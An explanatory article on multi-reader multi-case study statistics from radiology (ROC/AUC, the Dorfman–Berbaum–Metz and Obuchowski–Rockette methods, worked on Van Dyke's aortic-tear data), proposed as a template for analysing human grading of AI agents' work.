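# Multi-reader multi-case study designs from radiology as templates for grading AI agents

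## Readers, cases and why both are samples

In a multi-reader multi-case (MRMC) study, several experts each judge many cases, usually to find out which of two methods helps them judge better. Radiologists and statisticians developed the design to compare ways of imaging the body. In *Regulatory considerations for medical imaging AI/ML devices in the United States* (2023), Petrick, Chen and colleagues at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) list MRMC studies among the critical elements of many applications to market AI imaging software.

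The multi-reader multi-case design exists because experts are expensive. A typical study has 4 to 10 radiologists, 25 to 100 cases with the disease and 25 to 100 without it, according to *Roe and Metz identical-test simulation model for validating multi-reader methods of analysis* (2023). But a hospital buying a scanner wants to know whether its own radiologists will do better with its own patients. People who evaluate AI agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks such as repairing software with little supervision, have the same problem. They can pay a few specialists to grade a limited number of an agent's runs, but they want a verdict that would hold for other specialists and other work.

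### The parts of a reader study

In one multi-reader multi-case study, the physician Carolyn Van Dyke compared single "spin-echo" magnetic resonance images with a moving sequence for detecting a tear in the wall of the aorta. Five radiologists examined both forms of images from 114 patients, 45 with a tear and 69 without, and rated each on a five-point scale from definitely no tear to definitely a tear. *Multireader sample size program for diagnostic studies* (Hillis and Schartz, 2018) uses her data as its worked example.

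Each radiologist is a *reader* and each patient is a *case*. The two forms of imaging are the *tests*, which radiologists also call modalities. A *reading* is one reader's judgment of one case under one test, so Van Dyke's study took 5 × 114 × 2 = 1,140 readings. The experts spend their time making these readings.

To score the readings, the investigator needs a *reference standard*, an independent answer to the question of who has the disease. Common sources are a biopsy and, as *G4 & the balanced metric family* (2024) explains, a panel of expert clinicians who are not among the readers. If they were, readers would partly be grading their own answers. The investigator then condenses each reader's results under each test into one number, the *figure of merit*. Chakraborty, in *Chapter 16 DBM method background*, considers the choice of figure of merit the most critical step in the analysis.

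### From ratings to the area under a curve

The percentage of correct answers is a poor figure of merit. Metz (2006), in *Receiver Operating Characteristic Analysis*, points out that if one patient in a hundred has the disease, a reader can be 99 percent accurate by calling everybody healthy. Reporting two numbers avoids this problem: *sensitivity*, the share of diseased cases that the reader calls diseased, and *specificity*, the share of healthy cases that the reader calls healthy.

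Sensitivity and specificity both depend on how cautious the reader is. Metz imagines two equally skilled radiologists who read mammograms. One recommends a biopsy at the slightest suspicion, so she finds more cancers than the other but also sends more healthy women for biopsies. The two differ only in their decision threshold, the level of suspicion at which they act. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve removes the effect of that difference by showing every combination of sensitivity and false-positive rate (one minus specificity) that a reader could reach by moving the threshold.

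Six cases are enough to draw an ROC curve. Suppose a reader rates three diseased cases 5, 4 and 2, and three healthy cases 3, 2 and 1.

| The reader calls a case diseased at a rating of | Sensitivity | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1/3 | 0 |
| 4 or more | 2/3 | 0 |
| 3 or more | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| 2 or more | 1 | 2/3 |
| 1 or more | 1 | 1 |

Joining these points, starting from where both rates are zero, gives the ROC curve. The area under it, the AUC, is the probability that the reader rates a random diseased case above a random healthy one, with ties counted as half. There are nine such pairs here. The diseased cases rated 5 and 4 are both above all three healthy cases, which adds 6. The diseased case rated 2 is below the healthy case rated 3, tied with the one rated 2 and above the one rated 1, which adds 1.5. The AUC is therefore 7.5/9 = 0.83. Guessing would give 0.5 and perfect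 separation 1. Metz warns that when two curves cross, the test with the larger area may be the worse one at the false-positive rates that matter in the clinic.

In Van Dyke's study, the AUC averaged over the five readers was 0.941 for the spin-echo images and 0.897 for the moving ones. Another five radiologists, looking at another 114 patients, might not have produced a similar gap. Radiologists had reason to worry about this long before they had a method for checking it.

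### Early evidence that readers disagree

Yerushalmy (1947), in *Statistical Problems in Assessing Methods of Medical Diagnosis*, analysed a comparison of four kinds of chest X-ray for finding tuberculosis. Five experts read films of some 1,200 people in all four formats, then reread the standard large celluloid films two to three months later. On those standard films, one expert saw signs of tuberculosis in 56 people and another saw them in 100.

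Yerushalmy then showed how badly an analysis of one reader can mislead. Reader N had called 59 standard films positive. Of these, N missed 27 percent in the 35-millimetre format, 30 percent in a 4-by-10-inch format and 24 percent on large paper negatives. Most of the formats' apparent failure was N's own inconsistency, since N's first reading of the standard films had also missed 22 percent of those that N called positive the second time. N did best with paper, but two of the other experts did best with the 35-millimetre film and one did equally well with all three formats. When Yerushalmy counted only the majority view of the five readers, the miss rate was 10 percent for each alternative format.

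Later work found little improvement. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* (Brady, 2016) describes a 2010 study at Massachusetts General Hospital in which three experienced radiologists reinterpreted 60 abdominal and pelvic scans without seeing the earlier reports. They had major disagreements with a colleague's report in 26 percent of cases and with their own in 32 percent. Sixty scans is a small sample, but the readers were not interchangeable, or even consistent with themselves. In a much larger collection, described in a paper from SPIE, the optics and photonics society, 108 radiologists reported on the same 150 cases, and differences in skill among them were the main source of variability.

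### How investigators analysed reader studies before 1992

Many studies avoided the problem by using one reader. Obuchowski and Zepp (1996), in *Simple steps for improving multiple-reader studies in radiology*, reviewed the major papers in the *American Journal of Roentgenology* from the first four months of 1990 and of 1995. They found 18 single-reader studies of image interpretation and eight with several readers in 1990, and 29 with several readers in 1995. The University of Iowa, whose researchers maintain software for these analyses, also describes the traditional comparison as using a single radiologist for each imaging method.

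Investigators who did recruit several readers could pool the ratings as if one person had made them. According to *Evaluation of VGC Analyzer by Comparison with Gold Standard ROC Software*, Metz's curve-fitting program ROCFIT could handle only one reader, so users with more had to merge their data. A cautious reader's 3 may express the same suspicion as a bold reader's 4, so merged ratings separate diseased from healthy cases less well. Pooling therefore tends to lower the AUC itself, apart from any effect on statistical significance.

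The alternative was to run a separate significance test for each reader. This avoids mixing the readers' rating scales but leaves the investigator with five results and no rule for combining them. In Yerushalmy's study, the best imaging technique would have differed from reader to reader.

In a 1982 book, John Swets and Ronald Pickett set out a more principled approach, which estimated separately the variability due to cases, to differences between readers and to each reader's own inconsistency. Chakraborty used their methods in the 1980s to compare chest-imaging devices and found them close to unworkable. To estimate the effect of the case sample, the investigator had to divide the cases into a few subsets, perhaps three sets of 20, and see how much the AUC varied between them. Three values give an unreliable estimate, and another investigator might well divide the cases differently. Estimating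 a reader's inconsistency required the reader to go through some or all of the cases again. In a follow-up study, the calculation even produced negative variances, although a true variance cannot be negative.

Five readers who judge 200 cases under two tests make 2,000 readings, but these yield only ten AUCs, one for each reader under each test, which leaves little data for statistical analysis. In 1992, Donald Dorfman, Kevin Berbaum and Charles Metz found a practical way around this by deriving a set of case-level values, called pseudovalues, from each AUC.

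### Why 500 readings are not 500 observations

Pooling also makes a result look more certain than it is. Suppose five readers each judge the same 100 cases, and the figure of merit, the share of readings that match the reference standard, is 0.80. Treating the 500 readings as independent gives a standard error of √(0.80 × 0.20 / 500) = 0.018.

They are not independent. A hard case trips up most readers, and a weak reader makes mistakes all through the pile. Gallas (2022), in *Tutorial on Reader Study Designs and MRMC Analysis*, accordingly splits the variance of an average AUC into terms for readers, for cases and for the interaction between them, and divides each by its own sample size. For a plain share of correct readings the formula comes down to

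$$\text{variance} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{reader}}}{N_{\text{readers}}} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{case}}}{N_{\text{cases}}} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{rest}}}{N_{\text{readers}} \times N_{\text{cases}}}$$

A single reading in this example has a variance of 0.80 × 0.20 = 0.16. Suppose 0.002 of that comes from differences in readers' skill (a standard deviation of about 4.5 percentage points), 0.05 from differences in case difficulty, and the remaining 0.108 from everything else. These values are invented but not extreme. The variance of the average is then 0.002/5 + 0.05/100 + 0.108/500 = 0.0011, and the standard error is 0.033, nearly twice the naive figure. The 500 readings give about as much information as 143 independent ones would.

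Differences between readers account for just over 1 percent of the variance of a single reading here, but more than a third of the variance of the average, because the average includes only five readers. Adding cases does not reduce the variance that comes from readers. With 1,000 cases, the naive standard error falls to 0.006, but the correct one is still 0.022 and cannot fall below 0.020 with these five readers.

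Differences among readers and cases have less effect on a comparison of two tests than on an estimate for one test, provided the same readers judge the same cases under both. Chakraborty repeats an analogy from Robert Wagner, a specialist in the evaluation of medical imaging. Someone on shore measures the heights of the masts of two boats lying side by side in a rough sea. Each height varies widely, but the difference between them hardly changes because the same wave lifts both boats. Similarly, a reader's general skill and a case's general difficulty affect the results of both tests, so they largely cancel in the comparison. Variation in how much each reader gains from the new test does not cancel, since one reader may improve while another gains nothing or does worse. Gallas's formula therefore keeps its form for a comparison, with variances that now describe differences between the tests,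 and a small panel of readers still limits precision.

### Three claims a study can make

The claim an investigator wants to make determines which sources of variation belong in the standard error. Metz explains this by imagining the study repeated many times. A p-value concerns what would happen across those repetitions, so the investigator has to decide whether the radiologists, the cases, both or neither would change. Results would vary most if both changed.

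Statisticians call readers a *random* factor if the investigator regards them as a sample from a wider population and wants to draw conclusions about that population. Readers are a *fixed* factor if the conclusions concern only the people who took part. The same distinction applies to cases. The tests are always fixed, since nobody draws an imaging method at random from all possible methods.

If both readers and cases are treated as random, the claim is that other radiologists like these would do better with the new test on other patients like these. Metz argues that most studies should aim for this, because another laboratory that repeats the work will have different radiologists and patients. Hillis and Schartz advise using at least four readers for it, and preferably more. Treating readers as random does not make them representative, however. If all the readers come from one teaching hospital,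 the calculation will still work, but the result may apply only to that hospital's staff.

An analysis that treats readers as fixed and cases as random supports conclusions about how those same readers would perform on new cases. That may be enough for a clinic whose only radiologists are the three in the study. Hillis and Schartz also recommend this analysis as a first step when an investigator cannot afford four readers.

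An analysis that treats readers as random and cases as fixed supports conclusions about new readers on the same cases. It suits questions about the readers themselves, such as whether qualified radiologists outperform trainees on a given set of images. It does not show whether the result would hold on another set.

The narrower claims require fewer cases. Hillis and Schartz used Van Dyke's data to plan a study with five readers and an 80 percent chance of detecting an AUC difference of 0.05. The study would need 213 cases if both factors were random, 126 if the readers were fixed, and 166 if the cases were fixed. Using a smaller sample is legitimate only if the investigator wanted the narrower claim from the start. Someone who switches to fixed readers because the broader analysis just missed significance has answered a different question. Hillis and Schartz complain that authors too often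 fail to state which population their conclusions cover.

### The same problem in grading agents

The same reasoning applies when the cases are an AI agent's work instead of images. Suppose four software engineers each grade the same 50 pieces of work by one AI agent and 50 by another, and the second agent's average is higher. Some engineers grade more severely than others, some tasks are harder than others, and one engineer may prefer the second agent's tidy code while a colleague cares only whether it runs. The 400 grades, like the radiologists' readings, are therefore not independent. A company choosing between the agents will give them new tasks and have its own engineers judge the results, so it needs a conclusion that holds for new readers and new cases. An analyst who treats the 400 grades as independent when computing the standard error may report a lead that reflects little more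 than the taste of four people. Grading more of the agents' work would not fix this, for the same reason that 1,000 cases could not make up for having only five radiologists.

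## The Dorfman–Berbaum–Metz method of 1992

Analysis of variance is the usual statistical tool for dividing the variation in a table of scores among its sources. To separate the effect of cases from the effect of readers, it needs a score for every reading. Percentage correct provides these scores, since each reading is either right (1) or wrong (0). But the AUC compares a reader's ratings of diseased and healthy cases, so it is defined only for a set of cases. A rating of 4 for a diseased patient can't be judged good or bad without knowing how the same reader rated the healthy patients.

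Dorfman, Berbaum and Metz solved this with the jackknife, a technique that the statisticians Maurice Quenouille and John Tukey had developed in the 1940s and 1950s. It measures how much a case contributes to a result by recomputing the result without it.

### Leaving out one case at a time

Take one reader under one test. The analyst computes the AUC from all *c* cases and calls it θ, then removes case *k* and computes the AUC again from the remaining cases, which gives θ₍ₖ₎. The *pseudovalue* of case *k* is

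$$Y_k = c\,\theta - (c-1)\,\theta_{(k)}$$

The analyst then puts case *k* back, removes the next one and continues until every case has a pseudovalue. If removing a case lowers the AUC, the reader handled that case well, and its pseudovalue is higher than θ. If removing it raises the AUC, its pseudovalue is lower than θ.

The six ratings used earlier to draw an ROC curve gave an AUC of 7.5/9 = 0.833, so *c*θ = 5.

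| Case left out | AUC of the other five | Pseudovalue |
|---|---|---|
| Diseased, rated 5 | 0.750 | 5 − 5 × 0.750 = 1.25 |
| Diseased, rated 4 | 0.750 | 1.25 |
| Diseased, rated 2 | 1.000 | 0 |
| Healthy, rated 3 | 0.917 | 0.42 |
| Healthy, rated 2 | 0.833 | 0.83 |
| Healthy, rated 1 | 0.750 | 1.25 |

The six pseudovalues average 0.83, the same as the AUC. This always happens with the empirical AUC, also called the Wilcoxon AUC, which is calculated by counting pairs.

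A value of 1.25 looks odd, because no AUC can exceed 1. But a pseudovalue is not a probability. For the empirical AUC, a little algebra turns the formula into

$$Y_k = \theta + \frac{c-1}{n-1}\,(p_k - \theta)$$

where *n* is the number of cases in the same group as case *k* (diseased or healthy) and *p*ₖ is the share of the opposite group that the reader ranked correctly against it. The diseased case rated 2 earned 1.5 out of a possible 3 against the healthy cases, so its share is 0.5 and its pseudovalue is 0.83 + 2.5 × (0.5 − 0.83) = 0. The pseudovalue is therefore a stretched version of something quite intuitive, namely how well the reader placed this case among the cases it should differ from.

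### The model for the pseudovalues

Repeating the calculation for every reader under every test fills the table that analysis of variance requires. Dorfman, Berbaum and Metz then treated each pseudovalue as if it were an ordinary score for test *i*, reader *j* and case *k*, and described it as a sum:

$$Y_{ijk} = \mu + \tau_i + R_j + C_k + (RC)_{jk} + (\tau R)_{ij} + (\tau C)_{ik} + (\tau RC)_{ijk} + \varepsilon_{ijk}$$

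Here μ is the overall average. The letters in brackets are labels for single terms, not products.

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| τ (test) | How far this test's average lies above or below the overall average |
| R (reader) | How good this reader is under any test |
| C (case) | How easy this case is for anyone under any test |
| RC (reader by case) | How well this case suits this reader under any test |
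| τR (test by reader) | How much more or less this reader gains from the test than other readers do |
| τC (test by case) | How much easier or harder the test makes this case, whoever reads |
| τRC (all three) | What is peculiar to this reader on this case under this test |
| ε (error) | What would change if the reader read the same case again |

The test effect is fixed. All the other effects are random because each involves a reader, a case or a repeat reading. The model treats them as independent and normally distributed, each with mean zero and its own variance. Estimating the error variance separately would require a reader to judge the same material twice. *Chapter 17 Significance Testing using the DBM Method*, from Chakraborty's online textbook, calls this "a very boring task for the reader" and unnecessary, because the last two variances always enter the significance test together.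 They appear below as a single variance, σ²_rest.

The reader, case and reader-by-case terms cancel in a comparison of the two tests, as the wave did for the two masts. With *r* readers and two tests, the variance of the estimated difference is

$$2\left(\frac{\sigma^2_{\tau R}}{r} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\tau C}}{c} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{rest}}}{r\,c}\right)$$

### Testing for a difference

Analysis of variance measures these variances indirectly, through *mean squares*, which measure how much the averages in the table vary along each dimension. Each mean square mixes several variances in known proportions. The table shows the four mean squares that matter and their values for Van Dyke's study of tears in the aorta, as calculated in Chakraborty's chapter. The true difference between the two tests is *d*.

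| Mean square | Expected value | Van Dyke's data |
|---|---|---|
| Test | σ²_rest + *c*σ²_τR + *r*σ²_τC + *rcd*²/2 | 0.54676 |
| Test by reader | σ²_rest + *c*σ²_τR | 0.06282 |
| Test by case | σ²_rest + *r*σ²_τC | 0.09985 |
| All three | σ²_rest | 0.03997 |

If the tests are equally good, *d* is zero and the last part of the top row vanishes. What remains equals the second row plus the third minus the fourth. The test statistic is therefore

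$$F = \frac{MS_{\text{test}}}{MS_{\text{test×reader}} + MS_{\text{test×case}} - MS_{\text{all three}}}$$

The ratio should be near 1 if the tests do not differ and larger if they do. Van Dyke's data give 0.54676/0.1227 = 4.46. Converting this to a p-value also requires the denominator's *degrees of freedom*, which express how much information went into estimating it. There are about 15 here, despite the 1,140 readings, because only five people made them. Hillis and Schartz report a p-value of 0.0517 and a 95 percent confidence interval for the AUC difference from just below zero to 0.088.

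The same mean squares give smaller p-values for narrower claims. If the readers are treated as fixed, the divisor is the test-by-case mean square alone, which gives F = 5.48 and p = 0.02. If the cases are treated as fixed, the divisor is the test-by-reader mean square, which gives F = 8.70 and p = 0.04. Van Dyke's readings therefore reach the conventional 5 percent threshold for these five radiologists on new patients and for new radiologists on these 114 patients, but narrowly miss it for new radiologists on new patients.

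Test-by-case variation made up 49 percent of the denominator, which measures uncertainty. Test-by-reader variation made up 19 percent, and σ²_rest made up the remainder. The test-by-reader estimate implies that radiologists' true gains from the spin-echo images had a standard deviation of about 0.02 around an average of 0.044, but five readers are too few to estimate that standard deviation precisely.

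### When the figure of merit is a mean

Suppose the figure of merit is the average of scores *x*₁ to *x*_c, one for each case. Then *c*θ is the sum of all the scores, and (*c* − 1)θ₍ₖ₎ is the same sum without *x*ₖ, so

$$Y_k = c\,\theta - (c-1)\,\theta_{(k)} = \sum_{m} x_m - \sum_{m \neq k} x_m = x_k$$

Each pseudovalue is the raw score. With grades of 3, 4 and 5, for example, the mean is 4 and the mean without the 5 is 3.5, so the pseudovalue for the 5 is 3 × 4 − 2 × 3.5 = 5. The Dorfman–Berbaum–Metz method therefore becomes an ordinary three-way analysis of variance, with the same model and the same F ratio.

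Mean grades take this form. If several engineers grade two AI agents' work on the same tasks, the analysis can use the grades directly, without the jackknife. The model's normal distributions are then only an approximation, because grades on a five-point scale are not normally distributed.

The identity holds only for a mean over all the cases in the analysis, so it fails for some figures of merit that look like plain averages. *Effect of Image Enhancement Filters on the Detection of Periapical Radiolucent Lesions*, a 2026 reader study of dental X-rays, applied the jackknife to sensitivity and specificity as well as to the AUC, leaving out each of 56 cases in turn. Sensitivity is an average over diseased cases only. Leaving out a healthy case does not change it, so every healthy case gets a pseudovalue equal to the sensitivity. The pseudovalues of the diseased cases lie farther from the sensitivity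 than their right-or-wrong scores do. Jackknifing the diseased cases alone would return the raw scores.

### Are pseudovalues really separate observations?

The model treats pseudovalues as independent scores, although the analyst computes all of a reader's pseudovalues under one test from the same ratings. In the six-case example, if the reader had rated the first healthy case 1 instead of 3, the pseudovalue of the diseased case rated 2 would have been 0.67 instead of 0, even though its own rating stayed the same. Changing one raw score leaves the others unchanged, so this objection does not apply to the analysis of mean grades.

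Chakraborty acknowledges in *Chapter 20 Obuchowski Rockette (OR) Analysis* that Hillis and others have "rightly criticized" the assumption. He reports Hillis's view that the method works but lacks firm statistical foundations. Chakraborty thinks it works as long as the figure of merit is the empirical AUC, and Clarkson, Kupinski and Barrett later offered a justification for that case based on probability theory. The dependence between pseudovalues also weakens as the number of cases grows. With 50 diseased and 50 healthy cases, changing the rating of one healthy case can change a diseased case's pseudovalue by at most about 0.04.

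### The Roe and Metz simulations

Analysts can check by simulation whether the method works despite the objection. They generate artificial studies in which the two tests have the same average AUC, apply the method to each, and count how often the difference is significant at the 5 percent level. That should happen in close to 5 percent of the studies. Such validations typically use about 2,000 artificial studies for each setting, according to *Chapter 16 DBM method background*.

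Cheryl Roe and Charles Metz built the standard generator in 1997. It produces the rating that a reader gives a case, as a sum much like the one above:

$$X = \mu_{+} + R + C + (\tau R) + (\tau C) + (RC) + (\tau RC) + E$$

The constant μ₊ applies only to diseased cases and is the average amount by which their ratings exceed those of healthy cases. The generator draws the random terms separately for diseased and healthy cases. Roe and Metz left out terms that would shift both groups together, because a reader who rates every case one point higher has the same ROC curve. In one of their settings, μ₊ is 1.5, the case and test-by-case variances are 0.3 each, and the reader-by-case and remaining error variances are 0.2 each. Roe and Metz always required these four variances to add up to 1. The reader and test-by-reader variances are 0.0055 each, and the median reader has an AUC of 0.856.

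The two equations look alike, but the generator produces ratings, while the method analyses pseudovalues. The simulation therefore does not build the disputed independence into the data, so it is a fair test of that assumption.

Dorfman and colleagues followed in 1998 with simulations of ratings on a discrete scale, the kind that radiologists give. *Case sampling in LROC* (2001) says the earlier ROC simulations found the method "moderately conservative", meaning that it declared false differences less often than the nominal 5 percent. The same paper found it conservative for tasks in which readers must also locate the lesion. A conservative method misses real differences that a less conservative one could detect from the same readings.

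These results are reassuring only to the extent that the generator is realistic, and Chakraborty lists several faults in it. Roe and Metz gave the ratings of diseased and healthy cases the same spread, although ratings of diseased cases usually vary more. They did not account for lesions that are invisible on the image. They took their parameter values from data collected before 1997 and did not clearly describe how they chose those values.

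Hillis dealt with the unequal spread in 2012, in *Simulation of Unequal Variance Binormal Multireader ROC Decision Data*. In one of his settings, ratings of diseased cases have nearly twice the variance of ratings of healthy cases. He judged the method's performance excellent or acceptable with at least five readers and at least 25 cases of each kind. Many reader studies are close to these minimums.

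Two tests with equal average AUCs can still differ. In the setting above, some patients are harder to diagnose with one test, and others are harder with the other test. *Roe and Metz identical-test simulation model for validating multi-reader methods of analysis* shows how to remove such differences by moving the test-by-reader and test-by-case variances into the reader and case terms. Such simulations are relevant to studies that compare, for example, the same scanner at two slightly different radiation doses.

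### The corrections of 2005 to 2008

*Recent Developments in the Dorfman-Berbaum-Metz Procedure for Multireader ROC Study Analysis* (Hillis, Berbaum and Metz, 2008) brought together the corrections that Hillis and his co-authors had developed over the preceding years. By then, more than 100 published studies had used the original method.

*Monte Carlo validation of the Dorfman-Berbaum-Metz method using normalized pseudovalues* (Hillis and Berbaum, 2005) points out that when an AUC comes from fitting a smooth curve to the ratings, the pseudovalues do not average exactly to the AUC, and their average can even exceed 1. One repair is to shift all of a reader's pseudovalues under a test by the same amount, so that their average equals the original AUC. Hillis calls the results normalized pseudovalues. With fitted curves, the difference in AUC between Van Dyke's two tests was 0.041, but the unshifted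 pseudovalues gave an average difference of 0.031. Normalizing them lowered the p-value from 0.26 to 0.14.

Another repair changes what happens when a variance estimate comes out at zero or below, as it easily can with few readers. The original method then dropped that variance from the F ratio. Dropping the test-by-reader term amounts to assuming that every reader gains equally from the new test, on the evidence of perhaps four people. The revised method always keeps that term and drops only the test-by-case term:

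$$F = \frac{MS_{\text{test}}}{MS_{\text{test×reader}} + \max(MS_{\text{test×case}} - MS_{\text{all three}},\ 0)}$$

This change required a new formula for the degrees of freedom, because the original formula, combined with the new F ratio, occasionally gave a value close to zero and made the confidence interval extremely wide. For two tests, Hillis's formula divides the square of the new denominator by the square of the test-by-reader mean square and multiplies the result by the number of readers minus one, which is also the smallest value the formula can give.

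Hillis, Berbaum and Metz compared the three versions in 144 simulated settings, using both fitted curves and the empirical AUC. The table gives the results for fitted curves with normalized pseudovalues. With the empirical AUC, the versions produced false differences in 4.1, 4.6 and 5.3 percent of studies on average.

| Version | False differences declared, average | Range across settings | Average width of the 95% confidence interval |
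|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.6% | 1.1–6.2% | 0.188 |
| Test-by-reader term always kept | 4.3% | 1.7–6.7% | 2.7 × 10¹²¹ |
| Also with the new degrees of freedom | 5.1% | 2.5–7.7% | 0.184 |

The fully corrected method declares false differences about as often as it should on average, and its intervals are slightly narrower than the original method's. In the least favourable settings, it still declares false differences 50% more often than it should.

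Hillis, Berbaum and Metz reanalysed a comparison by Franken and colleagues in which four readers examined images of 100 newborns with and without a digital workstation. Both variance estimates were negative, so the original method dropped both terms and gave p = 0.37. The corrected method gave p = 0.06. Neither result is significant, but an investigator deciding whether to run a larger study would interpret them very differently. The lower p-value also needs some caution, because the test-by-reader mean square was less than a tenth of the mean square for the three-way interaction, while the model implies that its expected value is at least as large. The four readers probably agreed about the workstation more closely than another four would have.

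Researchers still use the method. *A randomized crossover study of cardiologist reporting of severe aortic stenosis*, published in 2026, used it to compare cardiologists' performance with and without AI assistance. But statisticians have developed the pseudovalue version only for fully crossed designs, where every reader judges every case under every test. Hillis and Schartz wrote in 2018 that all new development in the previous ten years had started from the model of Nancy Obuchowski and Howard Rockette. That model has a firmer statistical foundation and gives the same results for fully crossed designs when it also uses the jackknife.

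## The Obuchowski–Rockette model and its unification with the earlier method, 1995–2014

Obuchowski and Rockette analysed the AUCs rather than the individual readings. Under this approach, Van Dyke's study has only ten observations, one AUC for each radiologist under each form of imaging. *MRMCaov for R User Guide* (Smith and Hillis, 2025) lists them. The table shows these AUCs rounded, with gains calculated from the unrounded figures.

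| Radiologist | Moving images | Spin-echo images | Gain from spin-echo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.920 | 0.948 | 0.028 |
| 2 | 0.859 | 0.905 | 0.047 |
| 3 | 0.904 | 0.922 | 0.018 |
| 4 | 0.973 | 0.999 | 0.026 |
| 5 | 0.830 | 0.930 | 0.100 |
| Average | 0.897 | 0.941 | 0.044 |

The simplest analysis of this table is a paired t-test on the five gains. They average 0.044 with a standard error of 0.015, which gives t = 2.95 and p = 0.04. But all five radiologists read images from the same 114 patients. If these patients happened to have tears that show up unusually well on spin-echo images, all five gains would be too large. The t-test estimates uncertainty only from the variation among the gains, so it doesn't account for an error they all share. Obuchowski and Rockette kept the small table and added a correction for this shared error to the test.

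### The model and its three covariances

Their 1995 model describes the AUC of reader *j* under test *i* as a sum:

$$\hat\theta_{ij} = \mu + \tau_i + R_j + (\tau R)_{ij} + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

The first four terms have the same meanings as in the Dorfman–Berbaum–Metz model: an overall average, a test effect, a reader effect and a test-by-reader effect. The error ε is the difference between the reader's AUC in the study and the AUC the same reader would average over many similar sets of patients. It arises partly from the choice of patients and partly from the reader's inconsistency.

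The Obuchowski–Rockette model allows errors to be correlated, unlike an ordinary analysis of variance, which treats them as independent. Two errors have a positive covariance if the corresponding AUC estimates tend to be too high or too low together. The model has three covariances, one for each way two AUCs from the same study can be related.

| Covariance | The two AUCs come from | What they have in common | Estimate for Van Dyke's data | As a correlation |
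|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cov1 | The same reader, different tests | The patients, and how this reader copes with them | 0.000347 | 0.43 |
| Cov2 | Different readers, the same test | The patients, and how this test shows them | 0.000344 | 0.43 |
| Cov3 | Different readers, different tests | The patients only | 0.000239 | 0.30 |

The variance of a single error is 0.000802, and dividing a covariance by it gives the correlation.

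Cov2 minus Cov3 measures the chance variation that made the t-test misleading. Patients who are easy under both tests raise all ten AUCs but don't change the gains, and subtracting Cov3 removes their influence. The remainder comes from patients who happen to suit one test better than the other, an effect that all the readers share.

Averaging the earlier three-way model over its *c* cases makes this exact. The terms that involve cases merge into a single error for each reader and test, and the covariances become

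$$\text{Cov}_1 = \frac{\sigma^2_C + \sigma^2_{RC}}{c}, \qquad \text{Cov}_2 = \frac{\sigma^2_C + \sigma^2_{\tau C}}{c}, \qquad \text{Cov}_3 = \frac{\sigma^2_C}{c}$$

Cov2 − Cov3 is therefore the test-by-case variance divided by the number of cases. Hillis (2014), in *A Marginal-Mean ANOVA Approach for Analyzing Multireader Multicase Radiological Imaging Data*, uses this kind of averaging to explain which values the covariances can take. Obuchowski and Rockette had proposed on clinical grounds that Cov1 ≥ Cov2 ≥ Cov3. Since variances cannot be negative, Cov1 and Cov2 must be at least as large as Cov3, but the formulas do not require Cov1 ≥ Cov2. In Van Dyke's data, Cov1 and Cov2 are almost equal.

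### Estimating the covariances from one set of patients

An investigator has only one set of patients, so they cannot observe how the AUCs vary from one set to another. Analysts estimate that variation in several ways.

The jackknife recomputes all ten AUCs with each of the 114 patients left out in turn. Two AUCs that rise and fall together across these recomputations have a positive covariance. Removing one patient changes the AUCs very little, so the raw covariance is tiny, and a standard formula scales it up to reflect the variation expected between whole samples.

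With the bootstrap, the analyst draws 114 patients at random with replacement from the 114 in the study, so some patients appear more than once and others not at all. The analyst computes the ten AUCs for this sample, repeats the procedure many times and calculates the covariances across the repetitions.

DeLong's method works only for the empirical AUC and does not require recomputing it. For each case, the method uses the share of cases in the opposite group, diseased or healthy, that the reader ranked correctly against it. The pseudovalues are based on the same shares. To estimate the covariance of two AUCs, the analyst calculates the covariance of these shares over the diseased cases and divides it by the number of diseased cases. The analyst then does the same for the healthy cases and adds the two results.

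Whichever method they choose, analysts then average the covariances within three groups of AUC pairs. Van Dyke's ten AUCs form 45 pairs, of which 5 share a reader, 20 share a test and 20 share neither. The averages for these groups are Cov1, Cov2 and Cov3, respectively. Averaging assumes, for example, that every two readers are equally alike, which would be doubtful in a panel with three specialists from one hospital and two trainees from another.

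If the figure of merit is a mean grade, the jackknife estimate of the covariance between two graders' means reduces to the covariance of their grades across the cases, divided by the number of cases.

The choice among these methods makes little difference. For Van Dyke's data, Hillis and Schartz report p = 0.0517 with the jackknife, and Smith and Hillis report p = 0.0512 with DeLong's method. In *Determining Roe and Metz model parameters for simulating multireader multicase confidence-of-disease rating* (2022), Hillis, Smith and Chen simulated 10,000 studies resembling Van Dyke's. In these simulations, DeLong's method overestimated the error variance by 1.8 percent and underestimated the test-by-reader variance by about 3 percent.

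### Van Dyke's study by hand

The test statistic for new readers and new cases is

$$F = \frac{MS(T)}{MS(T{*}R) + r\,\max(\text{Cov}_2 - \text{Cov}_3,\ 0)}$$

where *r* is the number of readers. The mean squares come straight from the table of AUCs. For two tests, MS(T) is the squared average gain multiplied by *r*/2, and MS(T\*R) is half the variance of the gains.

| Quantity | Calculation | Value |
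|---|---|---|
| MS(T) | 5/2 × 0.0438² | 0.004796 |
| MS(T\*R) | Half the variance of the five gains | 0.000551 |
| Shared luck | 5 × (0.000344 − 0.000239) | 0.000525 |
| F | 0.004796 / (0.000551 + 0.000525) | 4.46 |

Shared luck makes up almost half of the denominator. The t-test left out all of it.

To turn F into a p-value, the analyst needs the denominator's degrees of freedom. With *t* tests, Obuchowski and Rockette used (*t* − 1)(*r* − 1), which is 4 here. This treats the whole denominator as if it were as uncertain as a variance estimated from five gains. Only MS(T\*R) is that uncertain. The covariances come from 114 patients, so they are much more precise. Hillis's formula of 2007, which the corrected Dorfman–Berbaum–Metz method also uses, takes account of this:

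$$df = (t-1)(r-1)\left[\frac{MS(T{*}R) + r\,\max(\text{Cov}_2 - \text{Cov}_3,\ 0)}{MS(T{*}R)}\right]^2$$

The formula treats the covariance part as known, so adding it makes the total larger but no more uncertain. The relative error therefore falls and the degrees of freedom rise. For Van Dyke's data, they rise from 4 to 4 × (0.001076/0.000551)² = 15.3. If the covariance part is zero, they stay at 4.

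The original formula gives 4 degrees of freedom, so F would have to exceed 7.71 to be significant at the 5 percent level. Hillis's formula gives 15.3, which lowers the threshold to 4.53, and Van Dyke's F of 4.46 falls just short. The p-value is 0.0517 with Hillis's formula and would have been 0.10 with the original. The 95 percent confidence interval for the gain runs from just below zero to 0.088, where the original formula would have given −0.014 to 0.101.

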